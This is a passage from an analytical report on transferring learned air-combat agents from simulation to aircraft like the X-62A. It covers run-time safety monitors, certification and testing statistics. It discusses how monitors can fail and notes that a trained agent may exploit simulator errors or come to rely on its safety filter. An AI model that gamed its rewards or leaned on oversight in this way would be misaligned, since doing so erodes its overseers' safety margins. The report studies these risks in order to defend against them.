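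The team then took a policy trained with a delay of 10 milliseconds, their estimate for the real system, and tested it in simulation with longer delays. Similar swings appeared. When they trained a new policy with a delay of 100 milliseconds, it flew with almost no swings.

Bøhn and colleagues believe that 100 milliseconds is much longer than the real delay. Training with that delay may therefore have worked partly by making the policy gentler, which would also protect against other errors in the model. The result is strong evidence that the delay used in training affects real flight, but weaker evidence that delay alone caused the swings.

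Another fault never appeared clearly in simulation. In flight, the policy consistently held the drone slightly off the commanded angle. Changes to the training reduced this error but did not remove it, so the team eventually corrected it by adjusting the commands sent to the policy.

### From real computers to real opponents

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real flight computers, running at their normal speed, to a simulated aircraft. The simulation must therefore run in real time. If the computers need new data every 20 milliseconds, the simulator has to finish each calculation within that time, so engineers may have to use a simpler flight model than they would like.

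In the next stage, a real aircraft fights a simulated opponent. Air forces already mix real and virtual enemies when they train human pilots, as Hunter (2022) reports in *Blending Live Enemies With Virtual Ones Is Transforming The Way Fighter Pilots Train*. According to AFRL, DARPA's dogfighting agents on the X-62A fought other AI agents in December 2022. In a test against a simulated opponent, the airframe, engine, wind and control delays are real, but the aircraft cannot collide with its opponent.

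Simulated opponents also help measure the gap between simulation and flight, because a team can use the same ones on the ground and in the air. If the agent then does worse in flight, the opponents' skill cannot be the reason.

A real radar cannot detect an aircraft that exists only in software, so a computer has to supply the sensor data too. This can hide navigation errors. If the software places the opponent 5 kilometres ahead of the agent's estimated position, an error in that estimate does not affect the distance between the two aircraft.

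Lockheed Martin's missile-evasion flights in 2025 also combined a real aircraft with simulated threats. Engineers first tested the agents in an F-16 simulator tuned to match the X-62A's aerodynamics and modified flight controls, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A aircraft hosts Lockheed Martin's tactical AI*. The agents then flew more than a hundred test points. Lockheed Martin says the students also gave feedback on software that monitors how closely an agent's performance in flight matches that in simulation. The company has not released the results.

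The X-62A can add another kind of test because it was built as an in-flight simulator. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program, expanding boundaries in flight testing of autonomy* mentions this history and the aircraft's variable stability, which lets engineers change how it responds to the controls. To imitate another jet, a computer calculates how that jet would respond to a command, then moves the X-62A's controls to produce the same motion. The X-62A can do this only within the limits of its F-16 airframe and engine.

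Engineers could use this ability to create a gap of known size between simulation and flight by programming the X-62A with damping ratios of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and flying the same policy each time. For the pull from 1 to 4 g in the earlier load-factor example, the predicted overshoots are 0.49, 0.28 and 0.14 g. The flights would show whether these predictions are right and how much error the policy can tolerate. No test of this kind appears in public accounts of the agent flights.

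Using the X-62A to imitate a new uncrewed jet would be less conclusive, because it would follow the designers' model of that jet, and any error in the model would carry over into the flight.

| Test | What becomes real | What is still modelled |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | The agent's flight software | The flight computers, aircraft, sensors and opponent |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The flight computers and their timing | The aircraft's motion, the sensor data and the opponent |
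| Real aircraft against a simulated opponent | The airframe, engine, air and control delays | The opponent, its weapons and the sensor data about it |
| X-62A imitating another jet | The air, the flight computers and the forces on the crew | The other jet's handling, and often the opponent |
| Real aircraft, sensor and opponent | The opponent's motion and the sensor data about it | The weapons, and an enemy's tactics and equipment |

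The X-62A reached the last of these stages in the HAVE HEAT flights, but it is not the aircraft that would go to war.

### Which connections affect transfer

The evidence is strongest for delay. *FlightBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared small quadcopters trained with and without delays, testing them in a simulator whose separate programs exchanged messages with a delay of about 45 milliseconds. On the hardest course, one method succeeded in 90 per cent of runs after training with random delays of 25 to 50 milliseconds, but in 30 per cent after training with none. For another method, the figures were 50 per cent and zero.

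The size of the benefit is uncertain because each figure comes from only ten runs and the training delays included the one used in the test. The comparison was also in simulation. Still, it and the flights by Bøhn and colleagues are good reasons to measure delays and train with them. Other drone developers already do this. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes varying part of the delay between 4 and 36 milliseconds during training.

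Yu and colleagues also flew a real drone while a computer supplied simulated camera images. A learned method flew less smoothly than a conventional one on all three courses, as it had in simulation. This suggests simulation can rank methods correctly even when its scores are wrong, though two methods are too few to establish a general rule.

Sun and Tan's tests with five types of fighter showed that the controller carrying out an agent's commands also affects how well learned behaviour carries over, at least between simulated aircraft.

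Other choices have less evidence behind them. Strand and colleagues hoped that exposing agents to several simulators would make them more robust, but they had not tested this. Lockheed Martin moved its missile-evasion agents through increasingly detailed simulators, but has not reported flying a comparable group that skipped those stages. None of the studies described here compares agents trained over HLA with agents trained over DIS or a custom link. The name of the standard probably matters less than the delays, update rates and data definitions that come with it. A team could test this by training the same agent over two links with matched timing and data, then flying both versions on the same aircraft.

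## Limiting the agent's commands in flight

No team can test a learned agent in every situation it may meet. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) notes that proving an autonomous controller safe by ordinary testing may take hundreds of billions of hours. The main proposal for flying such an agent anyway is run-time assurance, in which a separate monitor changes or overrides the agent's commands when a safety limit is near. Engineers then mainly have to prove that the monitor works, and it is much simpler than the agent. F-16 pilots have flown with a monitor of this kind since 2014.

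### Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted at the pilot over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

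The system gets the jet's position from GPS and looks up the surrounding ground in a digital terrain map. It repeatedly predicts the path the jet would follow if it began a recovery now. When that path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls about 5 g until the jet is clear of the terrain, according to Air Force Reserve Command. Because the system waits until the last moment, it rarely interrupts a pilot who is flying low on purpose. The pilot can override it.

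Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures as minimums when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

Counting saves requires judging whether each jet would otherwise have crashed. For the F-22, which has its own version of the system, the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves and Lockheed Martin counts one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. Fabara, writing for the 412th Test Wing, reports that 34 Air Force F-16s flew into the ground between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people. Given that rate of two to three crashes a year, the F-16 figure of about one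 save a year since 2014 is plausible.

Before the system entered service, testers triggered 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. At 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 560 recoveries. The system reached the F-35 in 2019, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy also plans to fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

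Auto GCAS works without any information about why the jet is heading for the ground, so it can protect the aircraft whether the pilot is unconscious or distracted, or a neural network is flying. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues consider this independence the main advantage of run-time assurance, because engineers don't have to verify the monitor again each time the controller changes. That would help a team that retrains its agent every few days and cannot rely on flights of the previous version.

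### Switching and filtering

Auto GCAS is a switching monitor. It does not change the pilot's commands until the last moment, when it replaces them with a prepared manoeuvre. Some switching monitors hand back control as soon as the danger has passed, while others keep it until the aircraft meets a set condition.

A filtering monitor makes smaller corrections, and makes them earlier. Engineers define a safety margin *h*, which is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. Many times a second, the filter looks for the command closest to the one requested that satisfies

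ḣ ≥ −α h

where ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a constant. The margin may shrink, but it must do so more slowly as it gets smaller. With α at 0.5 per second, a jet 100 metres above its altitude floor may descend at up to 50 metres per second. At 10 metres above the floor, the most it may descend is 5 metres per second. Engineers call a suitable *h* a control barrier function.

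The X-62A has a safety system, called the switching monitor, with more than 200 limits. When the jet reaches one of these limits, the system turns off the experimental software and restores ordinary F-16 handling. The limits are well within what the airframe can do, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues planned a hypothetical flight test, Have Leash, that would add a filter to this arrangement. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning would fly the X-62A or a Learjet into formation with a crewed aircraft. The filter would prevent collisions and keep the jet inside a geofence, a boundary in the air. If the filter failed, the aircraft's own safety system would act next, and then the safety pilot.

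The analysis checks whether each command in the system could be dangerous if it came too early or too late, lasted too long or never came. Applying this check to the filter could show that a sudden turn away from the lead aircraft is itself a hazard.

### How Guardrails blends two commands

Singletary and colleagues built a different kind of filter, Guardrails, for the X-62A. It mixes the requested command with the command for a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction is shorter.

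A jet can be inside its limits and still be certain to break them. One that is 100 metres from a geofence and flying straight at it at 200 metres per second has not crossed the line, but no turn will save it. Guardrails therefore defines the safe set as all the states from which the jet could complete the backup turn without breaking a limit. Many times a second, it does the following:

1. It predicts the jet's path over the next T seconds, on the assumption that the backup turn starts now.
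2. It finds the smallest safety margin anywhere on that path and checks that the jet finishes the turn within T seconds. The lower of the two results is *h*.
3. It calculates the weight of the backup command, λ = exp(−β max(0, h)), where β sets how close to the limit the filter starts to act.
4. It sends the jet the blend:

u = (1 − λ) × requested command + λ × backup command

When the jet is far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the request passes through almost unchanged. At the edge of the safe set, λ is 1 and the jet flies the backup turn. When there are several limits, Guardrails uses the smallest margin. The method doesn't solve an optimisation problem, so it needs less computing than most filters.

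Suppose an agent flies at 200 metres per second straight towards a geofence and asks to keep the wings level. The backup turn uses a bank angle φ of 60 degrees, which needs a load factor of 1 / cos 60° = 2. The radius of the turn is

R = V² / (g tan φ) = 200² / (9.81 × 1.73) ≈ 2,350 metres

The jet comes closest to the geofence a quarter of the way round the circle, after moving 2,350 metres towards it. If it starts 4,000 metres away, the smallest margin on its predicted path is 1,650 metres. With β at 1 per kilometre, λ is exp(−1.65), or 0.19. If the backup command is to roll at 20 degrees per second, the jet rolls at 3.8 degrees per second. The table shows the same calculation for other distances.

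| Distance to the geofence | Smallest margin on the predicted path | λ | Roll rate sent to the jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 3,650 m | 0.03 | 0.5° per second |
| 4,000 m | 1,650 m | 0.19 | 3.8° per second |
| 3,000 m | 650 m | 0.52 | 10.4° per second |
| 2,350 m | 0 m | 1 | 20° per second |

These figures ignore the few seconds it takes to roll into the turn, and each row assumes the jet is still flying straight at the geofence. In practice, it would have begun to turn long before the last row. Once it has turned 30 degrees, the rest of the backup turn takes it only half as far towards the geofence, so λ falls and the agent regains some control. A jet flying parallel to the geofence can follow it closely.

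The prediction has to be long enough to cover all of the jet's movement towards the geofence. The full turn takes 37 seconds. After 10 seconds the jet has moved 1,770 metres towards the geofence, so a prediction that stopped there would miss the last 580 metres. Guardrails avoids this by checking that the jet completes the turn.

Blending can briefly stop the jet from rolling when the agent and the backup turn command opposite rolls. If the agent commands a left roll of 10 degrees per second and the backup a right roll of 20, the two cancel out when λ is one third. The margin then keeps shrinking, and λ rises until the backup command outweighs the agent's and the jet rolls right.

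### The flights of September 2024

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024, in 14 test points over five flights. The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits:

- Load factor: with limits of 0.2 and 4 g, the pilot pulled hard on the stick and asked for far more than 4 g.
- Altitude: the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then to descend through a floor of 18,700 feet.
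- Position: the pilot flew at a geofence, and once Guardrails had turned the jet parallel to it, spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards it.
- All three together: in a test lasting ten minutes, the pilot attacked the limits repeatedly.

The jet stayed inside the altitude and position limits but exceeded the load-factor limits by fractions of a g. The team still counted all 14 test points as successes. Guardrails enforced the load-factor limits without blending, by restricting the commanded load factor to between 0.2 and 4 g. Singletary and colleagues attribute the overshoots to their simplified model of how the jet responds to that command, the same kind of error as in the earlier load-factor example.

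The jet also bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, because control switched rapidly between the pilot and the backup command. A more forceful filter would have reduced the bouncing but left the pilot less control. The guardrails also started acting fairly far above the floor, and in some tests the jet lost speed quickly.

A human pilot, not a learned agent, gave every command that Guardrails filtered on these flights. The pilot's attempts to break the limits were a demanding test, but an agent may send fifty commands a second and reverse any of them, which could turn a gentle bounce into a violent one. Also, with only fourteen successes, the true failure rate could be as high as 19 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, even if the test points were independent.

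### Filters over neural controllers

In 2024, Molnar and colleagues put a filter over a learned controller, but only in simulation. They used a stitched model of the X-62A, built from flight data, and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to hold a given altitude, heading and speed. The simulated jet flew towards another aircraft, and the filter changed the network's commands enough to avoid a collision. The filter relied on the team's simple seven-equation model, which shows that a filter can work even when its model is much cruder than the aircraft it protects.

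The test covered only one scenario, however, and holding a steady course is much easier than dogfighting. The simulator also stopped whenever the jet broke other limits, such as those on angle of attack or how fast the control surfaces can move. The filter's mathematics did not cover those limits, so the team adjusted the filter's settings by hand until the jet stayed within them. A filter tuned this way for one encounter may let the jet break those limits in another.

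Molnar and colleagues also found that one way of defining the safety margin worked for avoiding collisions but could fail at a geofence, because the resulting filter did not use roll. A proof of safety depends on the engineers choosing a margin that the aircraft's controls can maintain.

In April 2026, the Air Force Test Pilot School installed an outside developer's agent on the X-62A for a project called HAVE HOLIDAYS. According to Kohler, the project tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. Of the public reports, this one comes closest to describing a flight test of a filter on an agent's commands. Kohler does not say how the rules worked, whether they ever had to correct the agent or whether the agent had learned its behaviour.

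### The monitor's own model

A monitor that predicts an aircraft's path needs a flight model, which can be wrong just as the training simulation can. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues warn that safety guarantees no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from the model.

Guardrails' model ignores wind. In the geofence example, if the jet starts its backup turn at the last possible moment and a wind of 20 metres per second is blowing towards the geofence, the jet will drift about 370 metres over the line by the time it is flying parallel to it. If the jet is flying 10 per cent faster than its instruments show, the turn will be 21 per cent wider, which adds another 490 metres. Engineers can allow for such errors by moving the limit inwards or by predicting a range of possible paths, but both leave the agent less room.

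Still, this gap is easier to close than the agent's. The monitor's model only has to be accurate for one manoeuvre, which testers can fly hundreds of times, as they did with Auto GCAS. The agent can also learn to exploit simulator errors that raise its score, but it can learn to exploit errors in the monitor's model only if it trains with the monitor running.

The backup manoeuvre must also work from whatever state the agent leaves the aircraft in. The backup turn in Guardrails assumes that the jet is upright, but in a dogfight the jet may be upside down at the top of a loop, or too slow to hold a level turn at 2 g. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent rapid losses of speed, but those limits would rule out some effective dogfighting manoeuvres.

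The monitor also depends on sensors. If an aircraft loses GPS and its position estimate drifts by 0.8 nautical miles in an hour, the aircraft will be about 1.5 kilometres from its estimated position. It could cross a geofence while the monitor still calculates an adequate margin.

### Collisions with another aircraft

Avoiding another aircraft is harder than avoiding the ground because the other aircraft moves. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes an automatic system for avoiding other aircraft, developed by Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Research Laboratory, and a version that combines it with Auto GCAS. In a formation-flying test on the X-62A in 2015, the air-collision system only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was responsible for preventing a collision. Have Leash would have given that responsibility to the filter, but the lead aircraft would have flown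 a planned manoeuvre, whereas an opponent in a dogfight tries to be hard to predict.

A collision filter can also rule out tactics. Suppose two jets fly straight at each other at a combined 536 metres per second, as in the X-62A's closest passes, and the filter must move one of them 100 metres to the side with a 4 g turn. Leaving out the time needed to roll, the turn takes

√(2 × 100 / 39.2) ≈ 2.3 seconds

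In that time the jets close by about 1,200 metres. The simulated gun in the AlphaDogfight Trials had a range of only 914 metres, so this filter would turn the jet away before it could fire head-on. That would be useful in training, where the rules forbid head-on gun attacks, but it might not be in war, where a pilot may want to take the shot.

### Tactics and targets

A filter needs a margin that it can calculate from measurements and a backup manoeuvre that keeps the margin positive. It can therefore enforce an altitude limit but not good tactical judgement, because no instrument measures how good a tactic is and no manoeuvre is always safe in combat. Guardrails' backup turn, which lasts 37 seconds in the example above, would keep the jet inside its geofence but could expose its tail to a pursuer, who could then shoot it down.

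Simple software checks can reliably prevent weapons from firing outside an approved area or without a human's consent, whatever the agent requests. But they cannot verify that the agent has identified the target correctly. If an airliner's radar track is labelled as an enemy fighter, the checks receive the same wrong label as the agent. A backup command also cannot undo a shot once the weapon has fired.

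Hobbs, Mote and colleagues write that a monitor also adds expense, complexity, parts that can fail and openings for a cyberattack. They advise against using one where a simple controller could do the job, which supports Search's preference for the simplest reliable method.

### Whether an agent comes to depend on its filter

Developers must decide whether to run the filter while the agent trains. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers were still working out the best way to include a filter in training. On a real robot, a filter prevents damage while the policy is still poor. A simulated crash does no damage, so the choice depends on how it will affect the agent's later behaviour in flight.

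If an agent trains without the filter, the aircraft will respond to its commands in unfamiliar ways the first time the filter acts. The agent may command a left roll and the aircraft may roll right, which never happened in training. The safety filter therefore adds a new difference between simulation and flight.

An agent that trains with the filter may never learn to stay safe without it. If the filter pulls the jet up at the altitude floor every time, the agent loses no reward by diving at the floor, so training has no reason to correct the dive. It may even learn to use the filter as a free autopilot for tight turns at the boundary. The usual answer would be a penalty for each intervention, for example

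r′ = r − c |u − u_req|²

where r is the ordinary reward, u_req the agent's request, u the command the filter sends and c the size of the penalty. If c is too small, the agent will still lean on the filter. If it is too large, the agent may stay so far from every limit that it fights badly.

The risk of an accident is roughly how often the aircraft needs the monitor multiplied by how often the monitor fails, so it rises with dependence. The highest failure rate consistent with the Auto GCAS tests is one in 560. At that rate, the system would fail once in 56 million hours for a human pilot who needed it once in 100,000 hours, but about once in 560 hours for an agent that needed it once an hour. Auto GCAS's good record with human pilots is therefore weak evidence of how safe an agent would be if it relied on such a system constantly.

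A team can easily check whether the agent depends on the filter by freezing the policy, running the same simulated fights with the filter on and off, and counting how often the agent breaks a limit without it. In flight, the filter should stay on, but the team can record every intervention. If interventions are much more common in flight than in simulation, the agent is reaching its limits in ways the team did not expect from training, even if the filter has prevented every accident.

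## The evidence needed before an agent is cleared to fly and fight

A run-time monitor can keep a learned agent above the ground and inside its airspace, but people must still decide whether the agent may fly with no pilot aboard and whether it may fight. In the United States, different people make three separate decisions. The organisation that wants to use a simulator's results decides whether the simulator is accurate enough for that use. An airworthiness authority decides whether the aircraft is safe to fly. Senior officials decide whether the armed forces may field the weapon. An aircraft can be safe to fly but ineffective in combat, so one approval does not guarantee the others.

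### Accrediting the simulator

The Pentagon's instruction on models and simulations, DoDI 5000.61, distinguishes verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that the program does what its designers intended. Validation measures how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation is an official decision that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose.

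A team that trains an agent in a simulator and then presents its simulated record as evidence for clearing it to fly is using the simulator for two purposes. The simulator may be good enough for training but not for providing that evidence, because training can tolerate a fair amount of error if flight tests will catch the effects, while clearance evidence cannot.

Validators normally compare a model with flight data from conditions that engineers expect the aircraft to meet. During training, a policy may fly outside those conditions, for example at an angle of attack beyond the range of the aerodynamic tables. Validators therefore need a record of the conditions the policy flew in during simulation. If it spent 8 per cent of its fights in conditions with no flight data, its results there are unsupported, and those may be the conditions in which it won. For an enemy missile, there may be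 no real measurements to compare the model with.

Under federal law, a major weapons programme may not go beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing, and an assessment based only on modelling and simulation does not count as that testing. Simulation can still supply part of the evidence. The F-35's operational test included 64 simulated missions because real test ranges could not reproduce enough modern air defences. Those missions finished in September 2023, largely because the simulator took years longer than planned to build and validate. The decision on full-rate production had to wait for them.

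In December 2024, the Pentagon published one manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems and another on validating the models used in such tests. A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that the department still needed to update its test policies to support its modernisation plans.

### Finding the aircraft airworthy

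An airworthiness finding applies to one configuration of an aircraft, including its software, flown within stated limits. The US military's main list of criteria is a handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, which covers subjects including structures, engines, flight controls and computers. The programme must show how it complies with each criterion by analysis, inspection or test.

For conventional flight software, engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and test that code. Nobody can trace a requirement such as "do not pass within 500 feet of another aircraft" to particular weights in a neural network. A common measure of test quality, the share of the code that the tests have run, is also uninformative for a network. A simple network does the same multiplications whatever it observes, so a single test can run all of its code and reveal almost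 nothing about its behaviour.

In 2024 Breaking Defense reported that Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, had told reporters there was no pathway for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning for flight. The X-62A could fly learned agents because it was a research aircraft with safety pilots and a separate safety system. An uncrewed jet in ordinary service could not fly under the same arrangement.

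No public military standard appears to have filled the gap since. Programmes have instead kept the learned software out of the part that needs certifying. The VENOM kit does not change the F-16's core software, and collaborative combat aircraft keep their flight software separate from their mission software. An authority can then judge whether the flight software will keep the aircraft safe whatever commands the mission software sends.

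The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires less analysis of software in this design. It sorts software by how much control it has and how much harm a failure could do. Software that could cause a catastrophe with nothing able to intervene needs the strictest checks, including analysis of the code itself. If redundant, independent mechanisms guard against each hazard, the programme can skip the code analysis, but it must still analyse the requirements, architecture and design and carry out thorough safety tests.

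This is a sensible way round Valpiani's problem for an agent that sends headings or load factors to conventional software. It does not help with an agent that moves the control surfaces directly. It also works only for hazards that the flight software can detect, so it would not stop an agent that flies smoothly and legally towards the wrong aircraft.

### Directive 3000.09 and permission to field the weapon

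The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, and further testing if the system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning.

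The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons do not need this approval.

This division does not depend on whether the behaviour was learned in simulation, which is what matters for transfer. Under the plans that Search describes, a person will choose the targets and authorise weapons on collaborative combat aircraft. Such a jet would probably count as semi-autonomous even if it had learned all its manoeuvres and tactics in a simulator, so it would need testing but not the senior review. A missile-armed jet with a simple hand-written rule for choosing targets would need the review. That makes sense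 if the worry is who decides to kill, but it means the review does not check learned flying.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse the categories. The Pentagon can add to the confusion. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the 2023 text allows weapons that select and engage targets without further human action, provided they pass the review.

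The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version is the one to use. Michael Horowitz, who worked on that version, told Breaking Defense in June that there was "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum.

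The memorandum's definitions may be the useful part for learned agents. It defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions. Robustness includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions", which is much harder to show and much closer to the problem of moving from simulation to combat. The memorandum sets no required level for either. It called for standard methods of testing national security AI within 120 days (by early October), but officials were to review them before any publication, and some may stay classified.

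According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would make the directive's review process a legal requirement, set testing criteria, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and in the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would become law. The 2026 act, which is already law, requires a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, not due until 2027.

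### The people who would check

The Senate draft would give the job of checking autonomous weapons to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office independently assesses whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Liang reports that the same year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The office had already lost many of its civilian staff after an order from the Secretary of Defense in May 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. The remaining staff had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They told the auditors that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the office's list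 included only 15 of roughly 110 projects in the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route to fielding.

The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI is also short of staff. It had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials told auditors some weapons and other projects with AI do not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

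None of these audits examined a learned air combat agent, and the Air Force has its own testers, who have flown such agents for four years. But reviewing an agent independently takes skill, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the methods and tools for it as still emerging. An overstretched office is more likely to accept the developer's simulator and choice of scenarios, where shared errors are hardest to see.

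### European civil guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than most regulators in describing the evidence a learned system needs. Its rules do not cover military aircraft, but its guidance is a useful comparison. In the second edition of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, EASA asks developers to define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. They then have to show that the training and test data represent that domain, keep the test data independent, estimate how well the model will perform on data it has not seen, and verify the trained model again once it is installed on the aircraft's computer.

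That last check would have caught the rounding fault that Pope and colleagues found when they moved their agent to another graphics processor. The requirements on data are harder to apply to air combat. EASA wrote them for systems that learn from collected data, such as photographs of runways, and left reinforcement learning for later. For a dogfighting agent, the simulator generates the data during training, and what it generates depends on what the policy does. To show that the data are representative, the developer would have to validate the simulator in every situation the policy reaches.

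The 2024 guidance also covers only systems that assist a person or work in a team with one, and that finish learning before approval. EASA proposed its first formal specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. A civil developer could not yet use this guidance to certify something like an autonomous fighter, so the military has no finished civil method to adopt.

### How many flight hours would prove it

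Suppose an agent loses aircraft at an average rate of λ per flight hour, and the losses are independent. The probability of flying n hours without a loss is

P = e^(−λn)

If λ is so high that this probability is below 5 per cent, a clean record would be surprising, and testers can rule that λ out at the 95 per cent confidence level. Setting P to 0.05 gives

λ = 3.0 / n

If an agent flies without losing an aircraft, the upper limit on its loss rate, at 95% confidence, is about three divided by the number of hours flown. To show that an agent loses no more than one aircraft per 100,000 hours, testers therefore need 300,000 hours without a loss. At the 2026 rate for an F-16C, that flying would cost about $4.4 billion. Ten test aircraft, each flying 300 hours a year, would need a century to complete it. If testers lost one aircraft, the total would rise to about 474,000 hours.

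Good agents would also often fail the test. An agent whose true loss rate is one aircraft every 200,000 hours, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300,000 hours without a loss. An agent ten times safer than required would still fail about a quarter of the time.

An air force could collect this much evidence only after fielding the aircraft. The US Air Force has ordered both types of collaborative combat aircraft into production and wants at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). If 500 aircraft each flew 200 hours a year, they would take three years to reach 300,000 hours.

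### Simulated hours and retrained policies

It is tempting to make up the difference in simulation, where 300,000 hours are cheap. Some losses will have causes that the simulator reproduces, and others will have causes that it gets wrong or leaves out:

λ = λ(modelled) + λ(missing)

Suppose an agent has flown ten million simulated hours and 2,000 real hours without a loss. The simulated hours would put the loss rate from causes the simulator models below 0.03 per 100,000 hours. The real hours would put the total loss rate below 150 per 100,000 hours. The simulated hours barely change that limit, because they contain no information about the causes the simulator leaves out, which could account for all of it.

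Simulated hours become valuable when other evidence limits what the simulator could be missing. If flight tests show that the model predicts the aircraft's response well throughout the conditions the agent uses, an unmodelled stall is much less likely, and the simulated hours give a better estimate of the real risk of stalling. They still provide no evidence about a fault in a data link that the simulator does not include.

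Retraining weakens even the evidence from real flight, because flight hours count only for the version of the policy that flew them. If a fleet flew 100,000 hours a year and received a new policy every two weeks, each version would collect about 3,800 hours. With no losses in those hours, the upper bound on that version's loss rate would still be 78 per 100,000 hours, however many years the fleet had been flying. Hours from earlier versions do not carry over even when a change looks minor, because training adjusts weights that affect behaviour in many situations at once.

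Some evidence does survive a change of software, depending on what it describes:

| Evidence | After the team retrains the policy | After the flight control software changes |
|---|---|---|
| Aerodynamic data on the airframe | Still valid | Still valid |
| Measured accuracy of the simulated aircraft | Valid where the new policy flies in the same conditions | Needs new measurements |
| Tests of the run-time monitor | Mostly valid, but the agent may need the monitor more often | Needs at least some repeat tests |
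| Win rate, loss rate and pilot takeovers | Needs new measurements | Needs new measurements |

A programme that expects to retrain often should therefore spend its flying hours on the first three rows, where the results last longer.

### Crewed aircraft never had to meet this standard

Developers can fairly reply that nobody asks this of a new fighter or a new pilot. The F-35's development tests took about 17,000 flight hours. Even with no losses, those hours alone could not rule out a loss rate of 18 per 100,000 hours. A young pilot joins a fighter squadron with a few hundred hours, which is almost no statistical evidence. The F-16, a successful aircraft, has had a loss rate of roughly three per 100,000 hours over its service life. An agent that had to show only that it was no worse than the F-16 would need 100,000 hours without a loss, rather than 300,000.

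Requiring 300,000 clean hours before a first flight, or even before entry into service, would be unreasonable. But air forces accept limited statistics on aircraft and pilots because they have other evidence. Engineers know why wings break and can test a wing until it does. Instructors have watched thousands of students make mistakes and know which ones to look for, but nobody has comparable experience of how learned policies fail in combat.

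Pilots also differ from each other, so if one misreads a confusing radar picture, the next may not. Five hundred jets with the same policy will tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, and an enemy who discovers it can use it against all of them. A loss rate that is acceptable when losses come one at a time may be unacceptable if they could all come at once.

No pilot dies when an uncrewed jet crashes into the sea, so an air force might accept one loss every 10,000 flight hours, which takes 30,000 flight hours without a loss to show. The same rate would be far too high for collisions with crewed fighters, crashes on towns or shots at the wrong aircraft. The programme should therefore set a separate limit for each of these outcomes instead of a single loss rate.

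### A safety case for a learned agent

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The British military has long used safety cases. A safety case for a learned agent could combine several kinds of evidence that are each too weak on their own.

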